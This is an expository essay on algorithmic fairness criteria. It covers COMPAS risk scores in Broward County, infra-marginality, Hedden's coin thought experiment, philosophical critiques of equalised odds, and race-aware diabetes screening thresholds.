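To estimate the downside of equalising the error rates, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's data on 3,377 black and white defendants. Instead of using the COMPAS score, they built a model that predicted arrest for a violent crime within two years from all the available features except race. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS (0.75 against 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than chance). They then considered a hypothetical court that detains 30 per cent of defendants, the share COMPAS had rated a medium or high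 risk for violence.

With one cut-off for everyone, this court would detain 40 per cent of black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32 per cent of black defendants and 14 per cent of white defendants. The table shows what happens if the court adds a fairness requirement but still detains 30 per cent of defendants overall. "Low risk" means people the single cut-off would release.

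| Requirement | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by people released |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The court would detain 300 of every 1,000 defendants. Under equal false positive rates, those 300 would include 42 people it would otherwise have released, and it would release 42 riskier people in their place.

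Corbett-Davies and Goel estimate that if the court would otherwise detain everyone with a risk of at least 25 per cent, the best way to equalise false positive rates is a cut-off of about 31 per cent for black defendants and 17 per cent for white defendants. (Their paper prints these figures the other way round, which contradicts its own discussion.) The court would then detain a white defendant with a 20 per cent risk but release a black defendant with a 30 per cent risk.

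They argue that such a rule can harm both groups. It holds white defendants to a stricter standard than public safety requires. Most victims of violence know the offender, so the extra crimes by released black defendants would fall mainly on black communities. The higher cut-off also spares many harmless black defendants from jail, which this argument leaves out. But the model's cost c already includes the harm of detention, so if the court has set c correctly, the extra crime outweighs that benefit.

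Adding race to the Broward model did not improve its accuracy, which makes this case much closer to Scenario II than to Scenario I. In Scenario I, separate cut-offs on risk still produced a group-blind rule because they cancelled the group's effect on the risk estimate. In Broward there was little effect to cancel, so separate cut-offs would make the decision depend on race. The best rule for public safety is therefore group-blind, but the best rule with equal false positive rates has to use race.

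For sex, by contrast, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A court would therefore have to take sex into account to hold women and men to the same standard of risk, as Wisconsin's gender-specific tools do.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also suggest reducing the harm without separate cut-offs, by collecting better data, raising the cut-off for everybody, or supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them. These measures would not equalise the error rates, but fewer harmless people of either race would be in jail.

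### Why one cut-off gives different error rates

Whether a court holds two groups to the same standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, meaning those whose risk is close to the cut-off. Error rates such as the false positive rate are averages that also include people far from the cut-off on either side, so they vary with the group's whole spread of risk. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

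Suppose a court detains everyone with a risk of at least 25 per cent. Each of two groups has 1,000 defendants, some with a 10 per cent risk and some with a 40 per cent risk:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 10% risk, released | 800 | 500 |
| People with a 40% risk, detained | 200 | 500 |
| Base rate | 16% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 120 of 840 = 14.3% | 300 of 750 = 40% |
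| False negative rate | 80 of 160 = 50% | 50 of 250 = 20% |

The court treats people with the same risk the same way, and its risk estimates are exactly right. Yet the false positive rate is nearly three times as high in group 2, because more of its members are at high risk. To lower that rate to 14.3 per cent, the court would have to release about 321 of the 500 high-risk people in group 2 while still detaining all 200 in group 1.

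A group's false positive rate can also fall when nobody's treatment improves. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that police begin to arrest more black people for minor drug offences, and that courts release all of them because they pose little danger. Suppose there are 500 extra arrests, all of people with a 10 per cent risk. The same 300 harmless people would still be in jail, but the number of harmless defendants in group 2 would rise from 750 to 1,200, so the group's false positive rate would fall from 40 to 25 per cent.

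Unequal error rates do not show that the predictions are worse for one group, either. A model that Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted to the Broward data ranked black defendants by risk slightly better than white defendants, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.75. They could equalise the false positive rates by deliberately ignoring information about black defendants, but only when the AUC for that group had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing. This counts against the hope of Hardt and colleagues that requiring equal error rates will push designers to collect better data on the disadvantaged group. It counts more heavily against requiring equal false positive rates alone than against equalised odds, which also requires equal false negative rates. With predictions that poor, a court would miss most of the dangerous defendants in the group, and this would show up in the false negative rates.

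Error rates can differ even if base rates are equal. A group in which everyone had a 16 per cent risk would have the same base rate as group 1 in the table, but its false positive rate would be zero because nobody would reach the cut-off.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe how a dishonest official could exploit this to release every white defendant. Black and white defendants both have an average risk of 20 per cent, and the cut-off for detention is 30 per cent. The official uses criminal records to sort black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20 per cent. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everybody, but only black defendants are jailed. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS is therefore not enough to show that a score is unbiased. Comparing false positive rates would expose this official, but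 it would also flag an honest court with groups like those in the table. To tell the two apart, an auditor has to check whether the score uses all the relevant information about both groups.

### Rules that nobody would choose

The loss from equalising error rates in Broward depends on how the court weighs crime against detention. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) asked whether people who disagree about such weights might still agree that a rule is bad. They call a rule strongly Pareto dominated if every decision-maker in some class prefers the same alternative to it.

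The main example is a college that can admit a fixed share of its applicants. Some officials care only about how many students will graduate, while others also want, to varying degrees, more students from an under-represented group. The theorem assumes that the officials agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group, though they can disagree about how to weigh one group against another. It also assumes that the value of applicants varies smoothly, with no clusters at a single value, and that each group can contain people worth admitting.

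Under these assumptions, rules with equalised odds are strongly Pareto dominated for almost every possible population. "Almost every" has a technical meaning similar to "with probability one". Exceptions exist, but a tiny random change to the population would remove them. The main theorem is about a causal version of equalised odds, based on whether applicants would graduate if admitted, and the paper extends the result to the ordinary version.

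The proof essentially compares the number of cut-offs with the number of conditions they must meet. A rule that isn't dominated must have one cut-off per group, because the officials all rank people within a group in the same way. With two groups, filling the available places fixes one cut-off and equal true positive rates fix the other, so the false positive rates will match only by coincidence. The argument doesn't apply to Scenarios I and II, because the groups' ROC curves match. It also doesn't apply if only equal false positive rates are required, because two cut-offs are enough to fill the places and meet that one condition.

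In a simulation of 100,000 college applicants, the best policy satisfying causal equalised odds produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than another policy available to the college. The same reasoning applies to a court if everyone agrees who is dangerous enough to detain and ranks defendants within each race by risk.

The theorem does not give the size of the loss, which might be trivial in some populations. It also assumes that a rule's value is the sum of the values of its individual decisions, so it does not apply to someone who values equal error rates for their own sake. Such a person could accept somewhat worse results in return for equal rates without being inconsistent. Whether unequal rates are unfair in themselves is a separate question.

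### How far to trust the Broward figures

The estimate of 7 per cent more violent crime comes from one county and one detention rate, and the increase could be larger or smaller elsewhere. The model counts violent arrests over two years, although pretrial detention prevents crime only until the trial. The sample also leaves out people who spent much of those two years in custody and had no violent arrest, and they may differ from the people it includes.

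The measure of benefit also treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful, but jailing the only carer of young children does more harm than jailing someone who lives alone. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining black defendants might do more harm to society than detaining white defendants. If so, separate cut-offs could be the best policy even for a court with no interest in error rates.

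A more basic objection is that the data record arrests, not crimes. In the FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, American police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending did reoffend. If police catch black offenders more often than white ones, comparisons between the races will be wrong.

Such an error would weaken Northpointe's case more than ProPublica's. Suppose that police arrested every black defendant who reoffended but missed one in five of the white defendants who did, regardless of their scores. The real base rate for white defendants would then be 49 per cent, close to the 51 per cent for black defendants. The real false positive rate for white defendants would be 17.9 per cent instead of 23.5, so the gap between the races would be wider than ProPublica reported. Among defendants with a medium or high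 score, 74 per cent of white defendants would really have reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of black defendants, so those scores would no longer correspond to similar rates of reoffending for both races.

This problem is probably smaller for the estimates of the cost of equalising error rates. ProPublica's main figures count arrests for any crime, including minor ones such as driving with an expired licence, for which arrests depend heavily on policing practices. Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted only violent crime, for which the racial make-up of those arrested is in line with what victims report about offenders.

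## A coin-flip thought experiment: are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

Doubts about arrest records and about jail itself make it harder to judge the error rates in Broward County. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) avoids these doubts with a thought experiment about coins, in which a predictor that looks perfectly fair has different error rates for two groups.

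### Forty people, two rooms

Each person receives at random a biased coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into room A or room B. Everyone will flip their coin once. The predictor uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It does not use the room assignment.

Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest. Heads is the positive outcome:

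| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that favour heads | 12 labelled 0.75; 9 land heads | 10 labelled 0.6; 6 land heads |
| Coins that favour tails | 8 labelled 0.125; 1 lands heads | 10 labelled 0.4; 4 land heads |
| Base rate | 10 of 20 = 50% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Correct, of all heads calls | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
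| Correct, of all tails calls | 7 of 8 = 87.5% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| Share called heads | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 20 = 50% |

The predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden takes from the literature, including equal opportunity, predictive equality and demographic parity. It satisfies only calibration within groups, since three-quarters of the people with a score of 0.75 flip heads, and the proportion matches the score at every other value too.

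The base rates are the same in both rooms, but the predictor makes twice as many mistakes in room B. This is because error rates also depend on how clear-cut the cases are, and room A's coins are mostly far from 0.5 while room B's are close to it. In Chouldechova's theorem and that of Kleinberg and colleagues, the conflict between fairness criteria comes from unequal base rates. The coin example shows that a fair predictor can fail some fairness tests even when the base rates match.

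### What equal rates would require

Let a, b, c and d be the chances that a rule calls heads for coins labelled 0.75, 0.125, 0.6 and 0.4. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate is 0.6(a − b) in room A and 0.2(c − d) in room B. Equalised odds therefore requires

c − d = 3(a − b).

Now suppose the rule never gives a coin with a higher label a lower chance of a heads call. Then c and d both lie between b and a, so c − d can't be larger than a − b. Both conditions hold only if all four chances are equal, which means the rule ignores the coins.

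A useful rule with equalised odds must therefore sometimes favour a coin with a lower label over one with a higher label. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best such rule leaves the predictions in room B unchanged. In room A, it calls heads for a random 63.3 per cent of the coins labelled 0.75 and a random 30 per cent of those labelled 0.125. Both error rates are then 40 per cent in both rooms. Mistakes in room A double from four to eight, and nobody in room B benefits.

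This rule doesn't need the room as an input, but only because no label occurs in both rooms, so the label reveals the room. If some labels occurred in both, the rule would have to know the room to make the same correction. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) observes that the moral implications of techniques for enforcing fairness metrics have received much less attention than the metrics. The coin rooms show why the techniques matter, since even someone who wants equal error rates might object to achieving them with deliberately bad guesses.

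### What the coins rule out

Hedden is concerned with whether individuals are treated unfairly because of their group membership. The predictor treats nobody worse because of their room, and it uses the only relevant fact. If it is perfectly fair despite its unequal error rates, then unequal error rates can't be even slightly unfair in themselves.

One objection is that a prediction can't be unfair if nothing depends on it. Hedden replies that we could add prizes and penalties for each prediction without making the predictor unfair. Some philosophers also think that a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) similarly argues that predictive models are subject to their own standards of justice, separate from those for the decisions people make with them.

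Hedden rejects equal error rates as a necessary condition of fairness, but accepts that a gap can be evidence of unfairness. The random assignment to rooms helps to explain why. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 of the 40 people for room A, and only one of them produces Hedden's example. Luck would often produce smaller gaps among so few people, but it would almost never produce a large gap between two large groups. Such a gap means the groups differ in some way that affects the predictions, and an auditor has reason to find out how.

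Hedden also allows for policies that reduce the gap. A city that worries about the effect of a congestion charge on poor drivers could keep the charge and cut their income tax. Similarly, a court could keep an accurate predictor and use different risk thresholds for different groups, or the government could tackle the causes of crime. If none of this is feasible, Hedden thinks there may be good reason to modify or abandon a predictor that is fair in itself.

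The argument doesn't support a general requirement of group-blindness either. Suppose the coins have no labels, but the predictor has information that every coin in room A has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads and every coin in room B a 30 per cent chance. Its scores can be calibrated in both rooms only if they depend on which room a coin is in. Hedden would be inclined to give up group-blindness before calibration. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* gives a more realistic example, in which an employer knows that anxiety about a stereotype lowers a minority's scores on an aptitude test and adjusts for this effect.

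Calibration has critics too. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that we do not usually think a lack of calibration makes hiring unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Hedden's coin example doesn't resolve this objection, because it shows only that calibration passes one test.

### Would anyone rather be in the other group?

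In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness. In one example, a teacher grades papers from two discussion sections. Every paper deserves either an A or a B. In each section, 80 per cent of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. A false positive is a paper that deserves an A but gets a B.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
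| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| A papers that get a B | 2 of 20 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Correct, of all Bs given | 8 of 10 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| Correct, of all As given | 18 of 20 = 90% | 6 of 10 = 60% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that this mistake was four times as likely in his section as in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way there. If unequal error rates give nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has a valid complaint based on them, so they are not unfair.

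Long doesn't mention the last row of the table, which makes the example less clear. If the teacher had the same chance of misjudging any A paper, the error rates for A papers would match across the two sections. The A papers in section 2 may be closer to the borderline, in which case moving Filbert's paper would make no difference. But the teacher may instead expect weaker work from section 2 and mark it down when in doubt, which would give Filbert good reason to prefer section 1. The table alone can't rule out this second explanation, but Long does so by assuming that the grading procedure is the same for both sections.

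The argument therefore works best against complaints about group-blind rules. Scenario I shows what can happen when a score uses group membership. The most accurate score there is calibrated, and the lender applies one threshold to everybody. Yet the lender would refuse a loan to someone in group −1 with a financial record of 0.5 and give one to a member of group +1 with the same record. The person refused has an obvious reason to prefer being in the other group. Strictly, that reason is the use of group membership and not the gap in error rates, but the gap gives an auditor a clue that the score uses group membership, which calibration doesn't.

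Long's second argument is that equalising false positive rates can require changes that seem unfair. Suppose Broward County gave cash to everyone with a medium or high COMPAS score instead of considering them for jail. The false positive rate would still be nearly twice as high for black defendants, but the false positives would now receive money. To equalise the rates, the county would have to make it harder for black defendants to get the cash, or easier for white defendants. This is a good objection to the view that unequal rates always give us some reason to change the thresholds. It is weaker against someone who objects to unequal rates only when the mistakes harm a group that is already disadvantaged.

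Long also tries to explain why equal rates seem fair. In Long's example, 50 men and 100 women are short enough for a caving trip, and the organiser knows who they are but has only 120 places. A fair lottery would give each of them a 20 per cent chance of being excluded (Long's paper says 25), so the exclusion rates for suitable men and women would match. When the organiser has to guess people's heights, matching those rates generally requires a different threshold for each sex and increases the total harm from mistakes. Long thinks we wrongly apply our intuition about the first case to the second.

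Like Corbett-Davies and Goel, Long accepts that a court may need a higher threshold for black defendants if detention does them more harm. A high false positive rate can add to that harm, because jailing many harmless people from one neighbourhood may do more damage than jailing the same number from many places. So Long rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness and as a constraint, but still treats a gap in the rates as a reason to scrutinise the decisions.

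### Unequal errors as a warning sign

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives that warning more weight. Calibration helps us decide what to believe about someone, but fairness mostly concerns how we treat them, which depends on how we weigh false positives against false negatives. Airport security inconveniences many harmless travellers to avoid missing one terrorist. Criminal courts instead follow the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that followed this maxim only for white defendants would clearly be unfair.

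Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group, and calls equality of these ratios "error ratio parity". This is weaker than equalised odds, because a group with rates of 10 and 20 per cent has the same ratio as one with rates of 20 and 40 per cent. In ProPublica's Broward figures, the ratio is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. These ratios make it look as if missing a dangerous person were considered the worse mistake for black defendants, and jailing a harmless person the worse mistake for white defendants.

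Hellman accepts that unequal ratios can suggest unfairness without proving it. The ratios in Hedden's rooms are 3 and 1, although the predictor uses the same threshold in both. But unequal ratios show how a difference in base rates affects people, and Hellman thinks they create two obligations when the group has suffered discrimination.

The first is to check the data more carefully than usual, even if this is expensive, because records about such groups are especially likely to be wrong. The second is to consider whether the algorithm compounds an earlier injustice. Suppose that leaving school early predicts reoffending, and that black defendants left school early because their schools were bad. A court that uses this fact to detain them harms them further because of the earlier injustice, even if the prediction is accurate.

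An abstract in Aarhus University's *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) suggests that, instead of a special duty to avoid compounding injustice, we may have a duty to avoid making people worse off if they are already unjustly badly off. Under either duty, the wrong doesn't depend on error rates. A parole board that counts childhood abuse against a prisoner, another of Hellman's examples, may wrong that prisoner even if its error rates are equal across races.

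Hellman also answers the argument that equalising error rates in Broward would hurt black communities, because they would suffer most of the extra crime. If 91 per cent of well-prepared women got an A on an exam but only 42 per cent of well-prepared men did, men who never took the exam might benefit, because they would face less competition for jobs from the men who did. Hellman thinks this couldn't make the exam fair to the men who took it. Likewise, a benefit to black defendants' neighbours couldn't make unequal error rates fair to the defendants. A court still has to consider the neighbours' safety when it decides what to do, but that is a separate question from whether it treats defendants fairly.

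Hellman's preferred remedy is a more accurate algorithm, which may have to be group-aware. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black defendants, and an algorithm that uses race as an input could take that into account.

### People are not coins, and rooms are not races

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas COMPAS judges defendants using data about other people. They compare two ways of pricing car insurance. One uses only a driver's own record, and the other also uses the accidents of similar people, so a careful driver may pay for the recklessness of others. Viganò and colleagues think that the second way is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, because it doesn't treat the driver as an individual. They cite interviews by Binns and colleagues,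 in which some people accepted predictions from a person's own past but objected to predictions from other people's behaviour. (Interviews can show that people have this intuition, but not how common it is.)

A large public benefit might justify such predictions, but perhaps only if their mistakes do proportionate harm to each group. Equalised odds could be the test of whether the harm is proportionate. Viganò and colleagues claim only that Hedden's coin-flip example can't rule this out, not that they have shown it to be true.

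Hedden's second version of the example partly answers this objection. If we put borrowers into two rooms at random, a well-calibrated predictor of loan defaults may have different error rates in each room, but it treats nobody unfairly because of their room. This holds for any well-calibrated predictor, even one that learned from other people's data, so fairness doesn't require equal error rates across every possible grouping. Defenders of equalised odds have to explain why it requires them across race or sex.

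One answer is that race affects people's schooling, income and contact with the police, whereas a room has no effect on anybody's coin. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that algorithms in a structurally unjust society can't adequately recognise which cases are relevantly similar. For example, two defendants with three arrests each may look identical, but one may live where the police stop almost everybody. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, starts from relational equality, the ideal that people should relate to one another as equals, and argues for lowering black defendants' risk scores, which would be a group-aware rule.

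Hedden agrees that rooms are unlike races, but replies that a single fair predictor with unequal error rates is enough to show that equal rates aren't necessary for fairness. This is logically correct, but we can't infer from one example how often unequal rates are harmless in practice. The differences between rooms and races suggest that unequal rates are harmless less often than we might think from the coin example.

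### A different definition of a mistake

The philosopher David Gray Grant defends a revised version of equalised odds as a requirement of procedural fairness. He sorts people by whether they qualify for a certain treatment at the time of the decision, rather than by what happens later, as the usual version does. In a case like Hedden's, whether they qualify depends on their real chance of a given outcome. Someone whose coin favours heads therefore counts as a heads person even if the coin lands tails. Hedden's predictor makes no mistakes under this definition, so both error rates are zero in both rooms.

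The revision also deals with the infra-marginality problem from Broward. If a court knows everyone's true risk and applies one cut-off, it makes no mistakes in Grant's sense, however the risks are distributed.

The criterion still has force when the evidence is misleading. Suppose a court wants to detain people with a risk of at least 25 per cent. In each of two groups, 500 people have a 10 per cent risk and 500 have a 40 per cent risk, but the court knows only who has a job:

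| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk people without a job | 50 of 500 = 10% | 200 of 500 = 40% |
| High-risk people with a job | 100 of 500 = 20% | 100 of 500 = 20% |
| Average risk of people without a job | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Average risk of people with a job | 15.5% | 17.5% |

On this evidence, the court should detain people without a job in both groups, which would hold everyone to the same standard of risk. Even a perfectly calibrated, group-aware score would lead to the same decisions. But low-risk people in group 2 are four times as likely to go to jail as those in group 1. Grant thinks social marginalisation tends to produce misleading evidence of this kind, for example because common risk factors for reoffending partly measure a lack of economic opportunity.

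A group-blind court is in the same position as the employer with the uneven test, and can equalise these rates only by ignoring employment. To equalise them and still use employment as evidence, it has to consider the defendant's group or find out more about each defendant.

The main weakness of Grant's criterion is that nobody can observe a person's true risk. An auditor can calculate ordinary error rates from eight counts, but applying the revised version requires knowing each defendant's real chance of reoffending. Grant accepts that a court could therefore violate the requirement without being able to tell. The argument also relies largely on judgements about particular cases, and Grant leaves open why fairness should require equalised odds.

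Even the revised version can conflict with calibration. If race provides evidence about risk that no other available feature does, a calibrated score has to use race, as the most accurate score does in Scenario I. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a possible compromise called Spanning, a weaker condition related to calibration that is compatible with ordinary equalised odds even in non-trivial cases.

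### Comparing only similar people

*Fair equality of chances* gives a formula in which people who are equal in some morally relevant respect J should have the same expectation of an advantage U, whatever their group G. If J is the true outcome and U is the decision, this amounts to equalised odds. The formula helps to show that the disagreement about the coins is over what to choose for J, since the predictor fails if J is how the coin lands but passes if J is the coin's bias.

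In *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, Beigang (2023) uses a statistical method called matching to revise both equalised odds and predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive values. Honenberger, Ola and colleagues explain in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* that matching means building a dataset in which the groups have similar features. Beigang argues that revising the two criteria this way resolves the conflict between them.

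The two groups of defendants from the discussion of infra-marginality illustrate this. Group 1 had 800 people with a 10 per cent risk and 200 with a 40 per cent risk, and group 2 had 500 of each. Detaining the high-risk people gave false positive rates of 14.3 per cent in group 1 and 40 per cent in group 2. If we compare only 500 low-risk and 200 high-risk people from each group, the false positive rate is 120 of 570, or 21.1 per cent, in both. The false negative rates and positive predictive values also match.

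With matching, requiring equal error rates comes much closer to requiring a group-blind rule. If we match people on every feature the rule uses, and those features predict the outcome equally well in both groups, any group-blind rule has equal error rates in the matched data. A rule with different thresholds for the two groups usually won't. In Scenario II, after matching on wealth, a single wealth cut-off passes and the rule that corrects for group fails, which is the reverse of the result under ordinary equalised odds.

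The moral judgement therefore depends mostly on which features we use to match people. Someone who thinks wealth is a fair basis for lending will want to compare people with equal wealth, while someone who thinks the wealth gap is itself unjust will object that matching on wealth removes the difference that should concern us.

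## Diabetes screening: race in the score, one threshold for all, and unequal error rates

The labels on Hedden's coins gave their true chances of landing heads, but a doctor has to estimate a patient's risk and decide whether to use race in the estimate. That decision is separate from the choice of threshold. A clinic that uses race to estimate risk can offer a test to everyone above the same level of risk, or it can set a different threshold for each race. Both rules are group-aware, but one may offer a test to a patient when the other would not.

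About one in ten Americans has type 2 diabetes, and people who learn of it early can start treatment or change their diet. But screening takes time and money, and research by Aggarwal and colleagues suggests that it is worthwhile only for people whose risk is above about 1.5 per cent. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) compared several rules for choosing whom to screen, using data on 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70 from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) for 2011 to 2018. The survey includes a blood test, so it also detects undiagnosed diabetes. A false negative here is someone with diabetes whom the rule does not send for screening.

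### A blind score gets the risk wrong

One of their models used only age and body mass index (BMI). Among patients whose risk it estimated at 1 per cent, about 0.5 per cent of White patients and 1.6 per cent of Asian patients had diabetes. It generally underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. With a threshold of 1.5 per cent, nearly 14 per cent of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9 per cent of White patients would get one they could expect to do more harm than good.

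Adding race to the model largely removed these errors, but adding other information did not. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) gave a race-blind model about ten more facts about each patient, including family history, waist size, income and health insurance, and its risk estimates still had errors that differed by race. In Broward County, by contrast, adding race did not improve the prediction of violent crime.

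However, including race in a model doesn't fix the errors that come from training it on the wrong outcome. When Chohlas-Wood's team trained a race-aware model on doctors' diagnoses alone, it understated the risk for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, possibly because they have less access to doctors.

### One threshold, two false negative rates

With the race-aware score and a single threshold of 1.5 per cent, the clinic would screen 93 per cent of Asian patients, 90 per cent of Hispanic patients, 88 per cent of Black patients and 76 per cent of White patients. The false negative rate would be 1.7 per cent for White patients and less than 0.1 per cent for Asian patients. These rates differ because of infra-marginality, as in Broward. Far more White patients have risks below the threshold, and a few of them have diabetes.

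To equalise the false negative rates at 0.7 per cent, the clinic would have to screen White patients with a risk above 0.9 per cent but Asian patients only above 2.5 per cent. This would achieve equal opportunity but not equalised odds, although the false positive rates would also move closer together. Thresholds of about 1 per cent for White patients and 2.5 per cent for Asian patients would screen 85 per cent of each group. If one person in ten had diabetes in both groups, the single threshold would give false positive rates of about 74 per cent for White patients and 92 per cent for Asian patients. With thresholds of 0.9 and 2.5 per cent, the rates would be about 83 per cent for Asian patients and slightly higher for White patients.

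The drawback is that about 8 per cent of Asian patients, those with a risk between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent, would lose a worthwhile screening, and at least 9 per cent of White patients would gain one that isn't worthwhile.

### Two patients under three rules

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 and a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5. The race-blind model estimates the Asian patient's risk of diabetes at 1.15 per cent, but close to 2 per cent of similar patients have the disease. It estimates the White patient's risk at 1.9 per cent, while the actual rate among similar patients is 1.3 per cent.

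| | Blind score, one threshold (1.5%) | Race-aware score, one threshold (1.5%) | Race-aware score, two thresholds (Asian 2.5%, White 0.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian patient | Score 1.15%, no screening | Score near 2%, screening | Score near 2%, no screening |
| White patient | Score 1.9%, screening | Score 1.3%, no screening | Score 1.3%, screening |
| Asian patients who miss a worthwhile screening | Nearly 14% | None | About 8% |
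| White patients with a needless screening | About 9% | None | 9% or slightly more |
| False negative rate, Asian patients | Above 0.7% | Below 0.1% | 0.7% |
| False negative rate, White patients | Below 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

The rule with equal false negative rates gives both patients the same decision as the blind rule. Measured in real risk, both rules set a higher threshold for Asian patients than for White patients. Under the blind rule, an Asian patient with a score of 1.15 per cent already has a real risk of almost 2 per cent, so one who reaches 1.5 per cent has a higher real risk still. A White patient reaches 1.5 per cent with a real risk below 1.3 per cent. In Scenario I, the best rule with equal error rates was itself a blind rule.

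The two rules differ here, though, because the blind rule overcorrects. It screens about 79 per cent of Asian patients and 85 per cent of White patients, although Asian patients are at higher risk. It leaves about 21 per cent of Asian patients unscreened, compared with about 15 per cent under the 2.5 per cent threshold, so it must miss more Asian patients who have diabetes.

A clinic therefore can't combine a race-blind score, a single standard of actual risk and equal error rates. It needs race in the score to hold everybody to the same standard of risk, and race in the threshold too if it wants equal false negative rates with an accurate score.

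In a fourth combination, a clinic could keep the blind score and set a lower cut-off for Asian patients than for White patients. This would come close to the decisions of the race-aware score with one threshold. So we have to ask what real risk the threshold corresponds to in each group, not just whether a rule has one threshold or two, and that requires a score that is calibrated within groups.

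### How much is at stake for patients

The follow-up by Coots, Saghafian and colleagues assumes that finding a case of diabetes is worth 70 times the cost of a screening. If a screening costs $100, the Asian patient with a 2 per cent risk has an expected benefit of 0.02 × 70 × $100 = $140, so missing the screening loses them $40. The White patient has an expected benefit of $91, so the needless screening loses them only $9.

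Most patients get the same recommendation with or without race in the model, because their risk is well above or well below the threshold. In the follow-up, this is true of 84 per cent of Asian patients, 93 per cent of White patients, 96 per cent of Hispanic patients and 97 per cent of Black patients. The average gain from including race is about $1.50 a person. Asian patients gain $7.77 on average, while Black and Hispanic patients gain almost nothing.

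By the same arithmetic, equalising the false negative rates does limited harm. An Asian patient just below the 2.5 per cent threshold loses about $75, and a White patient just above 0.9 per cent loses about $37. But nobody whose screening decision changes can expect to gain, so Chohlas-Wood's team find equal error rates hard to justify here by their consequences.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, found the same pattern for other diseases. The decision was the same with or without race for 98 per cent of people for heart disease, 97 per cent for breast cancer and 95 per cent for lung cancer. They assumed the existing race-aware models were accurate, so they could measure what is lost by removing race but not whether those models were right. Race matters more when treatment is scarce, because the threshold then depends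 on how much treatment there is, and someone just below it may have a great deal to gain. If only the quarter of people at highest risk could have statins, using race would gain Black patients about 80 units of net benefit per 10,000 people, where one unit is the benefit of correctly treating one person. Without rationing, no group gained more than 17 units for any of the three diseases.

### The case against race in medical formulas

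Gains this small may not outweigh the objections to using race. Race is a crude stand-in for whatever causes the difference in risk. "Asian" covers people with ancestors from India, China and the Philippines. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* notes that racial categories correlate poorly with genetic ancestry. Doctors also don't always know which category to choose. A physician writing in Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) recalls having to guess patients' race or ask them about it because a heart-risk calculator required it.

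Sometimes a direct measurement can replace race. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) tested this with models of lung function. In NHANES, adding race to a model that included height reduced the average error for Black people by 29.5 per cent. Once the model also included sitting height and waist size, adding race reduced the error by only 0.9 per cent. But the reduction rose to 10.7 per cent after the researchers added immigration status, and in British data it never fell below 24.8 per cent.

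Another objection is that a race term in a formula teaches doctors to see racial differences as natural. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, give an example from the history of lung testing. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician who defended slavery, reported a 20 per cent "deficiency" in the lungs of Black people. If polluted air or dangerous work has damaged people's lungs, a formula that treats lower readings as normal for their race can hide the damage.

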